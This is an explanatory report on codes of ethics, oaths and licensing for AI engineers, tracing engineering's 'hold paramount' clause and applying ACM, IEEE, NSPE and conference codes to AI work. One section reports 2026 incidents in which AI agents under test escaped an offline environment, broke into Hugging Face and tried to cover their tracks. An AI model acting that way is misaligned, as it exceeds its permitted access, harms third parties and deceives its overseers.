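# Professional codes of ethics and proposed oaths for AI engineers

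## What codes, oaths and licences are, and who is bound by them

A code of ethics is a written statement by a professional body of the duties its members accept in their work. In 1906 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers, a forerunner of today's IEEE, voted to turn a speech by its president into a code. The debate and revisions took six years. By 1915 every major American engineering organisation had a code, according to the teaching text *Engineering Codes of Ethics* (Luegenbiehl and Davis, 1992). These early codes dealt mostly with duties to clients and fellow engineers, while later ones put the public first. The best-known code in computing is that of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which adopted its present text in 2018.

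In this report, an AI engineer is anyone who designs, trains, tests or deploys AI systems for a living, including machine learning researchers, whatever their job title. AI engineers can choose whether to join a professional society, which is a membership body for an occupation, and almost none of them need a licence. People have proposed changing this for years. Their proposals are called codes, oaths or licences, terms that are often used interchangeably despite their different meanings.

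### What each instrument adds

Suppose an AI engineer hides a failed safety test so that a product can launch on time. If she belongs to a professional society with a code, she has broken a duty she accepted. The society can reprimand or expel her, but it can't remove her from her job or stop her from building AI.

A professional oath is a solemn personal promise, usually spoken or signed before witnesses, to keep certain duties in one's work. The duties may be copied word for word from a code, but the oath adds the person's own promise to keep them. Someone who has never joined a professional society can still swear an oath. An oath alone gives nobody any new power over a person who breaks it.

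A licence is legal permission to practise an occupation, which a state board can refuse or take away. If the law required one for AI work, the board could stop an engineer from doing that work for any employer in its territory. A protected title only reserves a name, such as "professional engineer", for registered people. An engineer who lost the title could no longer use it but could still train models under another job description.

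Writers on AI mix up codes, oaths and licences. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) proposes that AI engineers should need a licence to build commercial AI products, and that they should develop technical and ethical standards for each domain and police themselves. Despite the title, an oath is the smallest part of that plan. Anyone asked to support "a Hippocratic oath for AI" needs to know which of these instruments is being proposed, since an oath ceremony takes an afternoon, while a licensing system needs legislation, a board, examinations and a way to hear complaints.

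### Why professions have codes at all

Luegenbiehl and Davis consider three explanations of why members of an occupation write down duties for themselves. They were writing about engineering, but each explanation leads to a different prediction about AI.

Imitation partly explains why engineering has codes of ethics. Occupations that want respect copy those that already have it, and law and medicine had codes. The American Bar Association adopted its code in 1908, four years before the electrical engineers adopted theirs. But engineers did not copy the lawyers' licensing or enforcement, and the early American engineering codes followed a British civil engineering model rather than an American legal one. Imitation also doesn't explain why engineers care what their codes say, since any respectable text would have served the purpose. If imitation is the main force behind the proposals for AI,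 they will probably produce a document that looks like medicine's but has little licensing or enforcement to support it. The frequent use of the word "Hippocratic" in these proposals is some reason to worry about that.

Another explanation is that a code is part of a bargain with society, in which the profession accepts restraints in return for high income and prestige. Luegenbiehl and Davis find this inadequate too, partly because society seems not to mind which of several codes engineers adopt. The early codes also said a good deal about how engineers should treat one another. They banned supplanting a colleague, for example, which the public had no reason to want and some reason to dislike. The bargain looks even weaker for AI, because engineers at leading AI companies already have the pay and standing without having accepted any restraint in exchange. A government that wanted to strike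 such a bargain would first have to withhold something, most obviously permission to do the work.

Luegenbiehl and Davis favour explaining a code as an agreement among the professionals themselves. Engineers want to serve a common ideal, roughly the efficient making of safe and useful things, and they can do so better if each can count on the others. Their example is Robert Lund, vice-president for engineering at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters for the space shuttle Challenger. On 27 January 1986, a meeting of engineers he chaired unanimously recommended against launching the next morning in near-freezing cold. Lund agreed with them until his boss asked him to think like a manager rather than an engineer. He then changed his mind, and the shuttle exploded during lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

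Without a code, an engineer in Lund's position can object only as a private person. The employer can treat the objection as a personal quirk and find an engineer who doesn't share it. But if employers know that any engineer would put safety first, they gain nothing by replacing the one who objects, so that engineer risks less by objecting. On this view, a code protects its members from undercutting one another, as a rule against working below a certain wage might.

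Of the three accounts, this one gives AI engineers the most reason to want a code, and they don't need a law to start. Gosier (2026), in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers*, reports much the same argument from Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, that engineers in a recognised profession could object to an order on the basis of professional norms "without having to resign".

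The account depends, however, on engineers mostly doing what the code requires, as Luegenbiehl and Davis acknowledge. Otherwise the code has no practical force, and each engineer is back to private judgment. An AI engineer who refuses to release a model needs some confidence that colleagues and engineers at rival companies would refuse too. It is far from obvious that they would. Civil engineers largely agree on what a safe bridge is, but AI engineers come from mathematics, physics, computer science and elsewhere, and they disagree about how dangerous their most capable systems are and whether anyone should be building them yet.

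### Which codes reach AI engineers

Several bodies have codes that cover at least some of the people who build AI.

| Body | What it is | Whom its code binds |
|---|---|---|
| ACM | International computing society | Its members |
| IEEE | International society for electrical and electronic engineering, with a large computing branch | Its members |
| NSPE (National Society of Professional Engineers) | US society for licensed engineers | Its members; licensed engineers also answer to state boards |
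| AAAI (Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence) | Society for AI researchers | Its members |
| BCS (formerly the British Computer Society) | British chartered institute for computing | Its members |
| NeurIPS and ICLR | Yearly machine learning conferences | People who submit papers, review them or take part |

In the mid-2020s the IEEE had roughly half a million members and the ACM roughly 100,000. Neither figure measures how many AI engineers a code covers, because both include students and many people in other fields, from power grids to chip design.

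A professional society's code binds its members in a fairly mild sense. *Making a Positive Impact*, the article that opened the revision leading to the ACM's 2018 code, describes the code as a social contract that all members have consented to and agree to again whenever they renew. It also explains that in 1992 the ACM shifted the code's main purpose from monitoring members towards educating them. Luegenbiehl and Davis found the engineering societies no stricter, since an engineer who broke a society's code was unlikely to be expelled or even formally censured. They thought such codes worked more like guides to conscience than like statutes.

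American states license professional engineers, and the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) helps regulate them through its state branches, much as state medical societies help regulate doctors. This makes the NSPE's code at least potentially enforceable, but only against registered engineers. Most engineers in the United States have never registered, and registration is even rarer in AI work.

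NeurIPS and ICLR are among the conferences where machine learning researchers most want to publish, and their organisers can reject a paper whose authors ignored the conference's code of ethics. This gives the organisers influence over research submitted for publication, but not over a company that trains a model and keeps the details to itself, as is now usual for the strongest models.

Some other documents look like codes but bind nobody. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019), a law review article, discusses several, including the ACM's seven principles for transparent and accountable algorithms and the IEEE's 2016 report *Ethically Aligned Design*. These documents describe what a good system should be like. For instance, people should be able to challenge its decisions, and its makers should describe where the training data came from. No one accepts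 them as a condition of membership. Katyal thought such efforts were worth having in the absence of government oversight, but would need regulators' participation to be most effective.

These rules leave a large gap because no general law requires people who build frontier models, meaning those among the most capable of their time, to belong to any of these bodies, submit a paper to either conference or hold a licence. By contrast, the law binds every American lawyer to the profession's code.

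Accounts differ on whether non-members have professional duties. The ACM addresses its code to computing professionals in general, but if the code draws its force from members' consent, as the ACM holds, it is hard to see how it could bind anyone who never consented. Luegenbiehl and Davis argue that Lund would have been obliged to act as an engineer should even if he had never joined a society or sworn anything. They base this duty on fairness, since a person who claims to be an engineer and benefits from the claim owes what other engineers owe.

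If they are right, an oath does not create the duty and refusing one does not remove it. But their argument applies less well to AI than to rockets, because many people who train frontier models have the job title "researcher" or "member of technical staff" and have never claimed to be engineers. One could reply that these people still benefit from the trust that careful colleagues have earned for the field. That seems a reasonable extension of the argument, but it assumes that the field already has common standards for its members to meet, which people dispute.

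### Codes for people and codes for models

In 2026 the phrase "code of conduct" also came to mean a set of rules for how AI models behave, which causes confusion. Microsoft published a draft of such a code for its own models on 14 September. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the draft is 37 pages long and that Microsoft intends it to guide model development in 2027 and beyond. According to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the draft would require the company's AI never to resist correction or shutdown, to communicate in ways humans can understand, and to treat any breach of the code as a failure, even if the breach would help it finish a task. Microsoft asked for public comments over six weeks and planned to train its models on the resulting code.

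Other companies have similar documents under other names. Anthropic has a constitution for its model Claude, and OpenAI has the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. Reuters notes that Anthropic expresses deep uncertainty in its constitution about whether Claude could have moral status, while Microsoft asserts in its draft that its AI is not conscious and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights.

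None of these documents is a code of ethics in the professional sense. A professional society writes its code for people, who can accept it, argue with it and vote to change it, and who answer for breaking it. A company writes a model code as a specification for a product and applies it through training. If the model departs from the code, the company has a defect to fix, but no one has necessarily acted unprofessionally. The company can also rewrite the code whenever it likes, whereas an engineer's professional duties are supposed to hold even when the employer would prefer otherwise.

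A code of conduct can also bind customers, as Microsoft's *Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct* does. It sets requirements for customers who use the company's AI services and forms part of their contract. Readers can usually classify a new "AI code of conduct" by asking who would be at fault for a breach: an engineer, a customer, or a company whose model did not comply.

Codes for people and codes for models are connected because people write the model's code, train the model on it, test whether the training worked and decide whether the result is good enough to release. A professional code would cover their conduct at each of those steps, including whether they reported a bad test result honestly.

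### Why the question returned in 2026

In June 2026, *It's time tech professionals had a standard to adhere to* (Thompson, 2026) called for a Hippocratic oath for the technology industry. The idea became more pressing in July, when OpenAI models undergoing internal tests broke out of an offline test environment, reached the internet and used a previously unknown exploit to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff had not directed the attack and did not know of it for several days. Roughly 700 agents took part and at times tried to cover their tracks, according to Reuters, which quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, calling the episode "a warning shot". Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own the same month. *New warnings about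 the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* (Veiga, 2026) describes how, by September, Anthropic's chief executive was urging the industry to slow down and two of the company's former safety researchers had complained publicly that existential threats were getting too little attention. In October Sharma renewed her call for a licensed profession with a code and an "oath", telling Gosier that she had not expected rogue AI "to be this soon". Since no employee ordered the break-in, a duty to refuse harmful orders would not have prevented it. A professional duty could have mattered only earlier, when people designed the test environment, judged it secure and decided how closely to watch it.

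## Writing the duty to put the public first

For an engineer who has to judge whether a test environment is secure, the most relevant duty in most engineering codes is to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". Writers on engineering ethics call this the paramountcy clause, and American engineers took about a century to agree on it. Copying it into a code for AI engineers also brings in some old disputes about who the public is, what welfare covers and how much priority "paramount" requires.

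### From client first to public first

The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) turned down an early version of the duty in 1877. According to Tara Hoke, ASCE's general counsel, the society's secretary, Gabriel Leverich, proposed a resolution against engineers staying in their posts after an employer had overruled them on a serious risk to life and property. The board thought the resolution unnecessary and possibly insulting, because it believed that no respectable engineer would put business before the public. It resolved instead that it was "inexpedient" to instruct members in their private professional duties. The society's first code, in 1914, had six rules about clients and fellow engineers and none about the public.

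The American Institute of Electrical Engineers went further in its 1912 code. Under section B.3, an engineer was to treat the protection of a client's or employer's interests as "his first professional obligation" and avoid every act contrary to it. Accounts differ on how the early codes treated duties to the public. Luegenbiehl and Davis report that early critics complained that an engineer's only duty to the public was to educate it. *Engineering Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, likewise holds that codes before the 1970s put the client or employer first and had little about the public. Yet in *Three myths about codes of engineering ethics* (2001), the same Michael Davis calls it a myth that the earliest codes put loyalty to a client or employer ahead of the public interest.

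The 1912 text doesn't fully support either side. Under section B.7, engineers had to "make every effort to remedy dangerous defects" in apparatus and structures, so education was not their only duty that protected the public. But they had to report such defects only to the client or employer, and under section D.17 they were to keep technical criticism out of the public press. An engineer whose client chose not to fix a danger could leave, since engineers were advised in another section to cut ties with questionable enterprises, but had no duty to warn anyone else. Davis's claim fits the civil engineers' code better, because that code never mentioned the public and so could hardly rank the client above it.

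Engineering codes used the word "paramount" earlier than the usual histories suggest. In 1924 the American Association of Engineers, which hoped to unite engineers of every kind, adopted a code whose first rule made the duty to public welfare "paramount to all other obligations". That code had little influence, and the first code that most of the profession accepted stated a much weaker duty to public welfare.

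That code came from the Engineers' Council for Professional Development (ECPD), a joint body of engineering societies. The January 1947 version, as quoted by the training provider PDHengineer, required engineers to "have due regard for the safety of life and health of the public". An engineer with "due regard" for safety must consider it but may still decide that something else matters more. All eight major engineering organisations adopted or assented to the code that year, and by 1955, according to Luegenbiehl and Davis, 82 national, state and local bodies had accepted at least a large part of it. The ECPD revised the code in 1963 but still did not put safety above all other concerns. A second encyclopedia article titled *Engineering Ethics* says societies were still committed only to "due regard" or "proper regard" when they rewrote their codes in the mid-1970s.

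The reversal came in the ECPD's 1974 revision, which made the public's health, safety and welfare the engineer's paramount obligation. The civil engineers borrowed from the ECPD's draft, shortened it and adopted "hold paramount" on 25 September 1976. Hoke gives their reasons in a second column. Two committees had objected that the existing code never mentioned the public welfare, which they considered an engineer's primary concern. Antitrust officials were already forcing the society to delete its rules on fees, and Vice-President Spiro Agnew had resigned over kickbacks connected with an engineering contract. On 5 October 1977 the ECPD approved a new text, apparently based on the civil engineers' shortened version, with the same seven canons in the same order and almost the same words.

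The IEEE adopted the phrase "hold paramount" 41 years after the civil engineers. Its 1979 code committed members to "protect" the public's safety, health and welfare and to speak out against abuses. IEEE (1990) replaced this with a promise "to accept responsibility in making engineering decisions consistent with" the public's safety, health and welfare. IEEE (2013), the revision of 25 November 2013, kept that wording but dropped "engineering". The IEEE's board adopted "hold paramount" in November 2017, amid growing interest in the ethics of AI. It also added a commitment to improve public understanding of new technologies, including "intelligent systems".

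The 2017 change was probably smaller in practice than it looks. A member who accepts responsibility for decisions "consistent with" public safety has already accepted a demanding standard, at least for decisions that are hers to make. The 1990 code also required members to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public, and that duty remains. The newer wording also ranks public safety first, which matters most to an engineer whose employer wants something else.

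### The wording now in force

NCEES, the national council of state licensing boards for engineers, has compared the wording of 13 codes. Eight of them contain "hold paramount", according to its *Summary of US Engineering Societies' Codes of Ethics*. The Institute of Transportation Engineers still used "due regard" in its 2017 text. Four codes matter most for people who write software or build AI. One is the Software Engineering Code of Ethics, which the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society produced jointly in 1999.

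| Code | Duty to the public | Duty to the employer or client | Duty on seeing a danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE | "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" | Avoid or disclose conflicts of interest; no general duty of loyalty | "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment" |
| NSPE | "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" | Act as "faithful agents or trustees" | After being overruled on a danger to life or property, notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority |
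| ACM (2018) | Treat the public good as "the paramount consideration" when weighing principles | Keep confidences, except where they are evidence that someone has broken the law or the code | Report signs of risk; whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders do not act |
| Software Engineering Code (1999) | "act consistently with the public interest" | Serve their best interests, so far as the public interest allows | Disclose actual or potential dangers to appropriate people or authorities |

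The preamble to the ACM's code advises computing professionals to think through problems where several principles apply, "understanding that the public good is the paramount consideration". This is guidance on weighing the principles, whereas the NSPE and the IEEE make the public's priority a duty in its own right.

The Software Engineering Code puts the public first by making loyalty conditional, so that engineers serve a client's interests only in ways consistent with the public interest. The IEEE had done the same in 1979, when members promised to be faithful agents "provided such actions conform with other parts of this Code". A condition on loyalty may suit a new code better than the word "paramount", because it makes clear what happens when the two interests conflict, without an argument over how much weight the public interest carries.

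### Who counts as the public

Luegenbiehl and Davis test several meanings of "public" by asking which of them rational engineers would want their colleagues to follow. If the public means everyone, a danger only to children or people with bad lungs doesn't count, so the duty is too weak. If it means anyone, engineers could never put even one person at risk, so they couldn't build aeroplanes or chemical plants.

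Luegenbiehl and Davis define the public as people whose lack of information, technical knowledge or time to deliberate leaves them vulnerable to what an engineer does. A person can therefore belong to the public with respect to one danger but not another. The Challenger astronauts were part of the public with respect to the O-rings, the booster seals that failed, because they did not know about the danger and so could not call off the launch because of it. They were not part of the public with respect to the ice on the boosters, since they knew about it and could have refused to fly. Luegenbiehl and Davis also reject the view that employees fall outside the public because their pay covers the risks, since an employee who doesn't know about a risk can't ask for more money to take it.

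This test gives sensible answers for AI. Hugging Face was part of the public in July 2026, because it had no warning that OpenAI's tests might reach it and no chance to object. A contractor who reviews a model's violent output is part of the public if nobody has told her what the work involves, but perhaps not if she knows and can decline. A user who clicks past the terms of service probably hasn't consented to much.

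The test also affects how an engineer can meet the duty. Robert Lund, who approved the Challenger launch, could have insisted that someone brief the seven astronauts and let them decide. An AI company can't brief everyone a widely used model might affect, many of whom will never use it, so its engineers will usually have to reduce the danger instead.

Some societies have avoided part of the problem by naming the people they want to protect. The American Nuclear Society's members hold paramount the safety of "the public and fellow workers", and chemical engineers must warn their employers about harm to colleagues as well as to the present or future public. The NSPE's 1954 code had a simpler rule, which required an engineer to guard against conditions threatening "life, limb or property" on work he was responsible for, whoever was in danger. Luegenbiehl and Davis think this rule would have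 made Lund's duty clear. It would also suit a code for AI engineers who don't want to argue about whether a tester or a customer's employee is a member of the public.

### How far welfare goes beyond safety

The 1947 code covered only life and health. By the 1970s the standard list also included welfare, which could include almost anything that makes people's lives better or worse. But an article reprinted in PDH Academy's *Engineering Ethics Course* (2014) observes that nearly all analysis of the clause has focused on immediate catastrophes, such as a building's collapse. It argues that engineers should ask what the public welfare is and how their designs might serve or undermine it.

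Even people who take welfare seriously tend to explain it in terms of safety. Luegenbiehl and Davis ask whether bribing officials to win engineering contracts threatens the public's safety, health or welfare. They imagine a society in which such bribes are legal and acceptable, and conclude that the best-qualified engineers would win fewer contracts, putting the public at greater risk. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't address harms that make nobody less safe.

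The reporting rules suggest that the societies themselves have been cautious. Chemical engineers hold welfare paramount, but their duty to give employers a formal warning covers only health and safety. The NSPE's rule has narrowed. In 1987 its members had to notify others if someone overruled them in circumstances that endangered the public's "safety, health, property or welfare". By 2019 the rule covered only circumstances that "endanger life or property". NSPE's *History of the Code of Ethics for Engineers* lists dozens of amendments, some of them a single word long, but does not mention this change.

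There is a good case for this combination of a broad duty and a narrow trigger. An engineer can consider welfare throughout a design, but requiring her to report every disputed effect on welfare to the authorities would be unworkable. For AI, however, the combination leaves many harms unreported. Suppose an engineer objects that a companion chatbot is making lonely users more isolated, and her manager overrules her. This is a harm to welfare, but under the current NSPE rule she has no duty to tell anyone else unless someone's life or property is in danger. An AI code would have to list such harms to require engineers to report them.

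### Absolute priority or heavy weight

"Paramount" can mean that the public's safety comes before every other interest, however large. It can also mean that safety counts for much more than other interests, but that a large enough interest can still outweigh it.

Suppose a company can release an AI product on Monday or test it for another month. If it releases on Monday, there is a 2% chance of an accident that does $10 million of harm to the public. The extra month would cut the chance to 1% but cost the company $3 million. The expected harm to the public is the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do. Assume the heavy-weight reading counts a dollar of harm to the public as much as ten dollars of cost to the company.

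| | Release on Monday | Test for another month |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to the public | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost to the company | $0 | $3 million |
| Total, with public harm counted ten times | $2 million | $4 million |

An engineer who gives safety absolute priority looks only at the first row and recommends the extra month, while one who gives it heavy weight looks at the last row and recommends Monday. The second engineer would recommend the extra month only if she counted a dollar of harm to the public more than thirty times as much as a dollar to the company.

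Luegenbiehl and Davis favour giving the public absolute priority. They define a paramount duty as one that takes precedence over all others, and they would let an engineer consider her own interests only when choosing between options that protect the public equally well. Taken literally, this could prevent any release, because the engineer would have to recommend another month of testing whenever it would remove a little more risk. Luegenbiehl and Davis themselves accept that engineering always involves some risk to someone.

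A workable version needs a threshold. The product must reach a certain level of safety regardless of the company's interests, which may count only beyond that level. In the example, the company must wait if the threshold is 1.5%, but may release on Monday if it is 2%. The NSPE had a similar threshold in 1987, when it told engineers to approve only documents that were safe "in conformity with accepted standards".

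Civil engineers can often look up such a standard. Lund couldn't, because that use of O-rings was too new, and AI engineers are often in the same position. If nobody else has set the threshold, the company will probably set it, even though the clause was supposed to stop the company from basing the public's level of risk on its own interests.

Heavy weight has a similar weakness, since somebody has to choose the weight. A manager who picks ten rather than forty can still claim to care far more about the public than about money. When harms are very large but uncertain, small changes in the estimates or the weight can reverse the answer. The arithmetic also leaves out fairness. *Engineering Ethics* notes that engineers tend to accept a risk when the likely benefits outweigh the likely harms, while representatives of the public tend to ask whether people agreed to the risk and who gets the benefits.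 In the example, the company saves $3 million while other people bear the extra risk.

None of the four codes settles whether the duty to the public has absolute priority or only heavy weight. "Hold paramount" ordinarily suggests absolute priority, while the ACM's "paramount consideration" fits heavy weight at least as well. An AI code would be clearer if it set a minimum level of safety that no commercial reason could override and told engineers to weigh safety against cost only above that level.

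### When the employer overrules the engineer

The faithful agent duty requires an engineer to serve an employer or client loyally and keep its confidences. In American civil engineering, it is older than the duty to the public. It was the first duty in the ASCE's 1914 code and dropped to fourth in 1976, below the paramountcy clause.

Luegenbiehl and Davis point out that the phrase is ambiguous, because a faithful agent might do what the employer asks or what is good for the employer. These differed in Lund's case, because his employer and its client both wanted a launch that turned out to be a disaster for both. An engineer who warns of a danger is therefore often the more loyal employee. The duties to the employer and to the public conflict when the employer understands the risk and accepts it because other people will suffer most of the harm.

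In 1912 the electrical engineers told members in responsible charge of work not to let "non-technical persons" overrule them on purely engineering grounds. Few employees could have insisted on that, and it would not have helped Lund, whose boss was also an engineer. The NSPE's rule II.1.a allows for employers sometimes getting their way. If someone overrules an engineer's professional judgment in circumstances that endanger life or property, the engineer must notify her employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate".

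Loyalty gives way at that point, and so does confidentiality, because the NSPE's rule against revealing a client's information exempts disclosures that the code authorises or requires. The engineer doesn't have to win the argument or resign. Leverich's resolution of 1877 would have made her leave, but the NSPE requires her to withdraw from a project only if the client insists on plans that do not meet applicable engineering standards. She must then also notify the proper authorities.

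Other societies ask for less. In its 2017 code, the ASCE told engineers whose judgment had been overruled to explain the possible consequences to the client or employer. Chemical engineers had to do the same and "consider further disclosure, if warranted". The current IEEE code requires members to disclose dangers promptly but does not specify to whom. The IEEE code has not contained a faithful agent clause since 1990, and it does not explain how members whose contracts forbid disclosure should reconcile that obligation with their duty to disclose.

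Under Rule II.1.a, the engineer has to work out which authority is appropriate. The NSPE admits that the vagueness of "appropriate authorities", a phrase common in engineering codes, is a problem. A structural engineer worried about a building can usually go to the local building department. For an engineer worried about an AI model, the right office may depend on the country and the kind of danger, and sometimes may not exist. A code for AI engineers could name the office or provide its own contact point.

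The rule also applies only after someone has overruled an engineer's judgment. An AI engineer who notices a hole in a test environment may never have been asked for one. Guidelines published with the ECPD's 1977 code covered this case by requiring engineers to inform the proper authority whenever they observed conditions they believed would endanger public safety or health. Neither version protects the engineer's job. Three engineers on San Francisco's BART rail system lost theirs in 1972 after raising safety concerns.

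### Is the clause too vague to guide anyone?

People who had to enforce the clause were among the first to complain about it. In April 1976 the ASCE's Committee on Professional Conduct told the board that the proposed code and its guidelines contained too many phrases that were "ambiguous, subject to various interpretations", and hard to enforce. The committee claimed that it could not have investigated some of its past and current cases under the new canons, but these objections did not persuade the board.

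Davis calls the claim that codes are too vague to provide much guidance another myth. His work with Luegenbiehl shows how he would defend this view. Readers interpret a general word by asking what its authors were trying to do. "Bachelor" means an unmarried man in a marriage statute and a new graduate in the instructions for a degree ceremony, and hardly anyone gets confused. If the paramountcy clause is read as a way to let engineers put safety first without risking their careers, it left Lund two acceptable choices. He could refuse to approve the launch or insist on the astronauts' informed consent.

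That definite answer shows that the clause has content. But Luegenbiehl and Davis needed several pages of careful argument to reach it, while Lund had only one evening. Their defence also doesn't solve the conduct committee's problem, since a rule can guide a conscientious engineer and still be too loose to discipline a careless one.

Licensed engineers have had published opinions to guide them as well as the clause itself. The NSPE set up a Board of Ethical Review in 1954 to apply its rules to hypothetical cases (NSPE, 2026), and Luegenbiehl and Davis count about 200 opinions in the volumes published up to the 1970s. AI engineers have no comparable collection about their own work. *Engineering Ethics* finds surprisingly little discussion of what the clause requires, apart from whether engineers may or must blow the whistle once something has gone wrong. The codes contain little about anticipating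 problems before they get out of hand, which is most of an AI safety tester's job.

### Do engineers have any authority over public welfare?

The philosopher John Ladd objected to the idea of a professional code of ethics. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Objections to and Mischievous Side Effects of Codes of Ethics* (2015) summarises him as arguing that codes "confuse ethics with law-making". Ethics proceeds by deliberation and argument, so a professional society's board can't settle an ethical question by vote, just as it can't settle a mathematical one that way. Ladd also held that professionals have no special moral standing. Engineers know more than other people about bridges or software, but that doesn't make them experts on what is good for the public.

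In a related complaint, the engineer Samuel Florman argued in 1983 that engineers should not decide how society uses its technology, just as soldiers do not decide when a country goes to war and judges do not write its laws. *Engineering Ethics* gives the usual reply that engineers are in the best position to tell the public what a technology can do and to warn of its defects, and that they can do this without deciding all its uses.

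Davis answers Ladd by distinguishing three meanings of "ethics" in his Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Engineering and ethics* (1998): ordinary morality, the philosophical study of morality, and special standards that apply to the members of a group because they are members. Ladd's objection is convincing for the first two, since nobody can make lying right by passing a resolution. But engineering codes belong to the third kind, which Davis compares to law, and a group can make rules for its own members. On this view, engineers who adopt the paramountcy clause are only agreeing on what to expect of one another, not claiming special insight into the public good.

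This reply works well for safety. An engineer who reports that a seal may fail in the cold, or that a model can get out of its test environment, is using knowledge that other people lack, and almost everyone agrees that the harm would be bad. It works less well for welfare, because members who hold welfare paramount still have to decide what welfare is. Two equally competent AI engineers may disagree about whether a chatbot that comforts people but takes up their evenings is good for them, and a professional agreement to put welfare first won't resolve that disagreement.

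*Why Do Engineers Wear Black Hats?*, an article in a civil engineering journal, describes the codes as paternalistic and proposes changing them to bring the public into engineering decisions. The definition of the public that Luegenbiehl and Davis prefer also supports involving the public, since people need less protection from engineers once they understand a risk and can refuse it. Much of Ladd's and Florman's criticism does not defeat Rule II.1.a, because an engineer who notifies an authority passes the decision to someone else. A duty to refuse work she believes is bad for society, which several of the oaths proposed for scientists and engineers include, would be harder to defend against their criticism.

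## Using the existing codes to decide a case

An engineer who accepts that the public comes first still has to judge how good her evidence is and decide whom to tell, what to keep confidential and when to go over her manager's head. Lesser-known clauses in the same codes deal with these questions, and she will usually need several of them at once.

### The clauses that matter most for AI

AI engineers are likely to need Principle 1.2 of the ACM's code, "Avoid harm", before any other. The code defines harm as negative consequences, especially significant and unjust ones (ACM, 2018). People who cause harm by accident must undo or reduce it as far as they can, and people who build harm into a system on purpose must ensure it is ethically justified. Computing professionals must also report any signs of risks in a system that might lead to harm. If leaders do nothing, whistleblowing (reporting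 the danger outside the normal chain of command) "may be necessary". But "capricious or misguided reporting of risks can itself be harmful", so professionals should assess the situation carefully before they report.

The drafters made this duty easier to trigger. The first draft, printed in *Making a Positive Impact*, required members to report risks of "serious personal or social harm", and only after thoroughly assessing every relevant aspect. The final version covers any harm and requires only a careful assessment. This helps AI engineers, because a thorough assessment of a new model can take months, while the release may be days away.

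Principle 2.5, on evaluating systems, is the only principle that mentions machine learning. It requires "extraordinary care" in finding and reducing the risks of machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers must reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, or not deploy it. Most frontier models have risks that nobody can reliably predict, so in practice the principle allows a company to release one as long as somebody keeps reassessing its risks. The ACM doesn't define "extraordinary care" or say how frequent the reassessments must be, so a careless company could easily claim that it complies.

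Principle 1.7 protects confidential information such as trade secrets and research data, unless it is evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's own rules or the code. An engineer may then disclose it, but only to appropriate authorities. The exception covers evidence of a violation, not of a danger. A log of a model behaving dangerously in a test doesn't by itself show that anyone has done wrong, but it might if a manager hid the log from people who needed it, or released the model without the care that Principle 2.5 requires.

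Principle 3.7 covers systems that become part of society's infrastructure, such as those in health care, government or education. Makers of these systems have to monitor how much society depends on them, since the makers' responsibilities may grow with that dependence. Where no suitable standard of care exists, computing professionals have a duty to make sure someone develops one. The principle is mainly for leaders, but the ACM counts anyone with influence over others in an organisation as a leader, which would include many senior engineers with no staff.

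The ACM applies several of these principles in one of its fictional cases. The makers of a web filter for schools and libraries train it on feedback from users, and activists apparently exploit this to get pages about gay marriage, vaccination and climate change blocked. In the ACM's analysis, Principle 2.5 called for extraordinary care because the filter used machine learning, and under Principle 2.9 the makers should have protected it better against deliberate misuse. Principle 3.7 also obliged them to correct the problem because schools had come to rely on the filter.

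The Software Engineering Code of 1999, the IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics*, is more specific about approval. Under clause 1.03, engineers may not approve software without "a well-founded belief that it is safe" and good reason to think that it does what its specifications require and has passed suitable tests. This puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to approve, so an engineer can withhold approval without showing that the product is dangerous.

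Several other clauses support that one. Engineers must disclose any actual or potential danger that they reasonably believe the software poses (1.04), state how uncertain their estimates are (3.09) and document significant problems (3.11). Managers must not ask engineers to do anything inconsistent with the code (5.11) or punish anyone for raising ethical concerns about a project (5.12). Engineers must keep an employer's information confidential only where doing so is consistent with the law and the public interest (2.05), a much wider exception than the ACM's.

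The IEEE's code is far shorter. Besides disclosing dangers promptly, members agree to be "honest and realistic in stating claims or estimates based on available data", to accept honest criticism of technical work and to correct their errors. They also agree not to retaliate against anyone who reports a violation, and not to injure other people's reputations or jobs through false or malicious actions. An engineer who accuses a manager of hiding a danger therefore needs to have her facts right.

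### The machine learning codes

The code the AAAI adopted in January 2019 copies the ACM's almost word for word, including the passages on whistleblowing and extraordinary care, and changes "computing professional" to "AI professional". One of the few changes weakened the rule on privacy. The ACM lets professionals use personal information only for legitimate ends and without violating anyone's rights, whereas the AAAI requires only that they follow the applicable laws and regulations. The ICLR conference, by contrast, told researchers that ethical considerations should override "technical legality" in their use of data.

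The ICLR code also borrows from the ACM's and includes the duty to report signs of risk. It adds that researchers should disclose a system's limitations and potential problems to "any party that may deploy the system", which would cover a company's customers. But researchers report risks through the conference's own procedures, and the code's definition of research excludes routine testing. An engineer who runs standard safety tests before a product launch may therefore fall outside the code.

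The NeurIPS code applies to research submitted to the conference. Authors should consider whether others could use their work to injure or kill people, whether it could open security holes, and what safeguards a model with a high risk of misuse needs before release. NeurIPS does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. People can report violations to a conference hotline, but the code has no rule for an employee whose manager has overruled her. According to NeurIPS (2026), ethics reviewers advise on the papers that the main reviewers flag, but the main review process alone decides what to accept.

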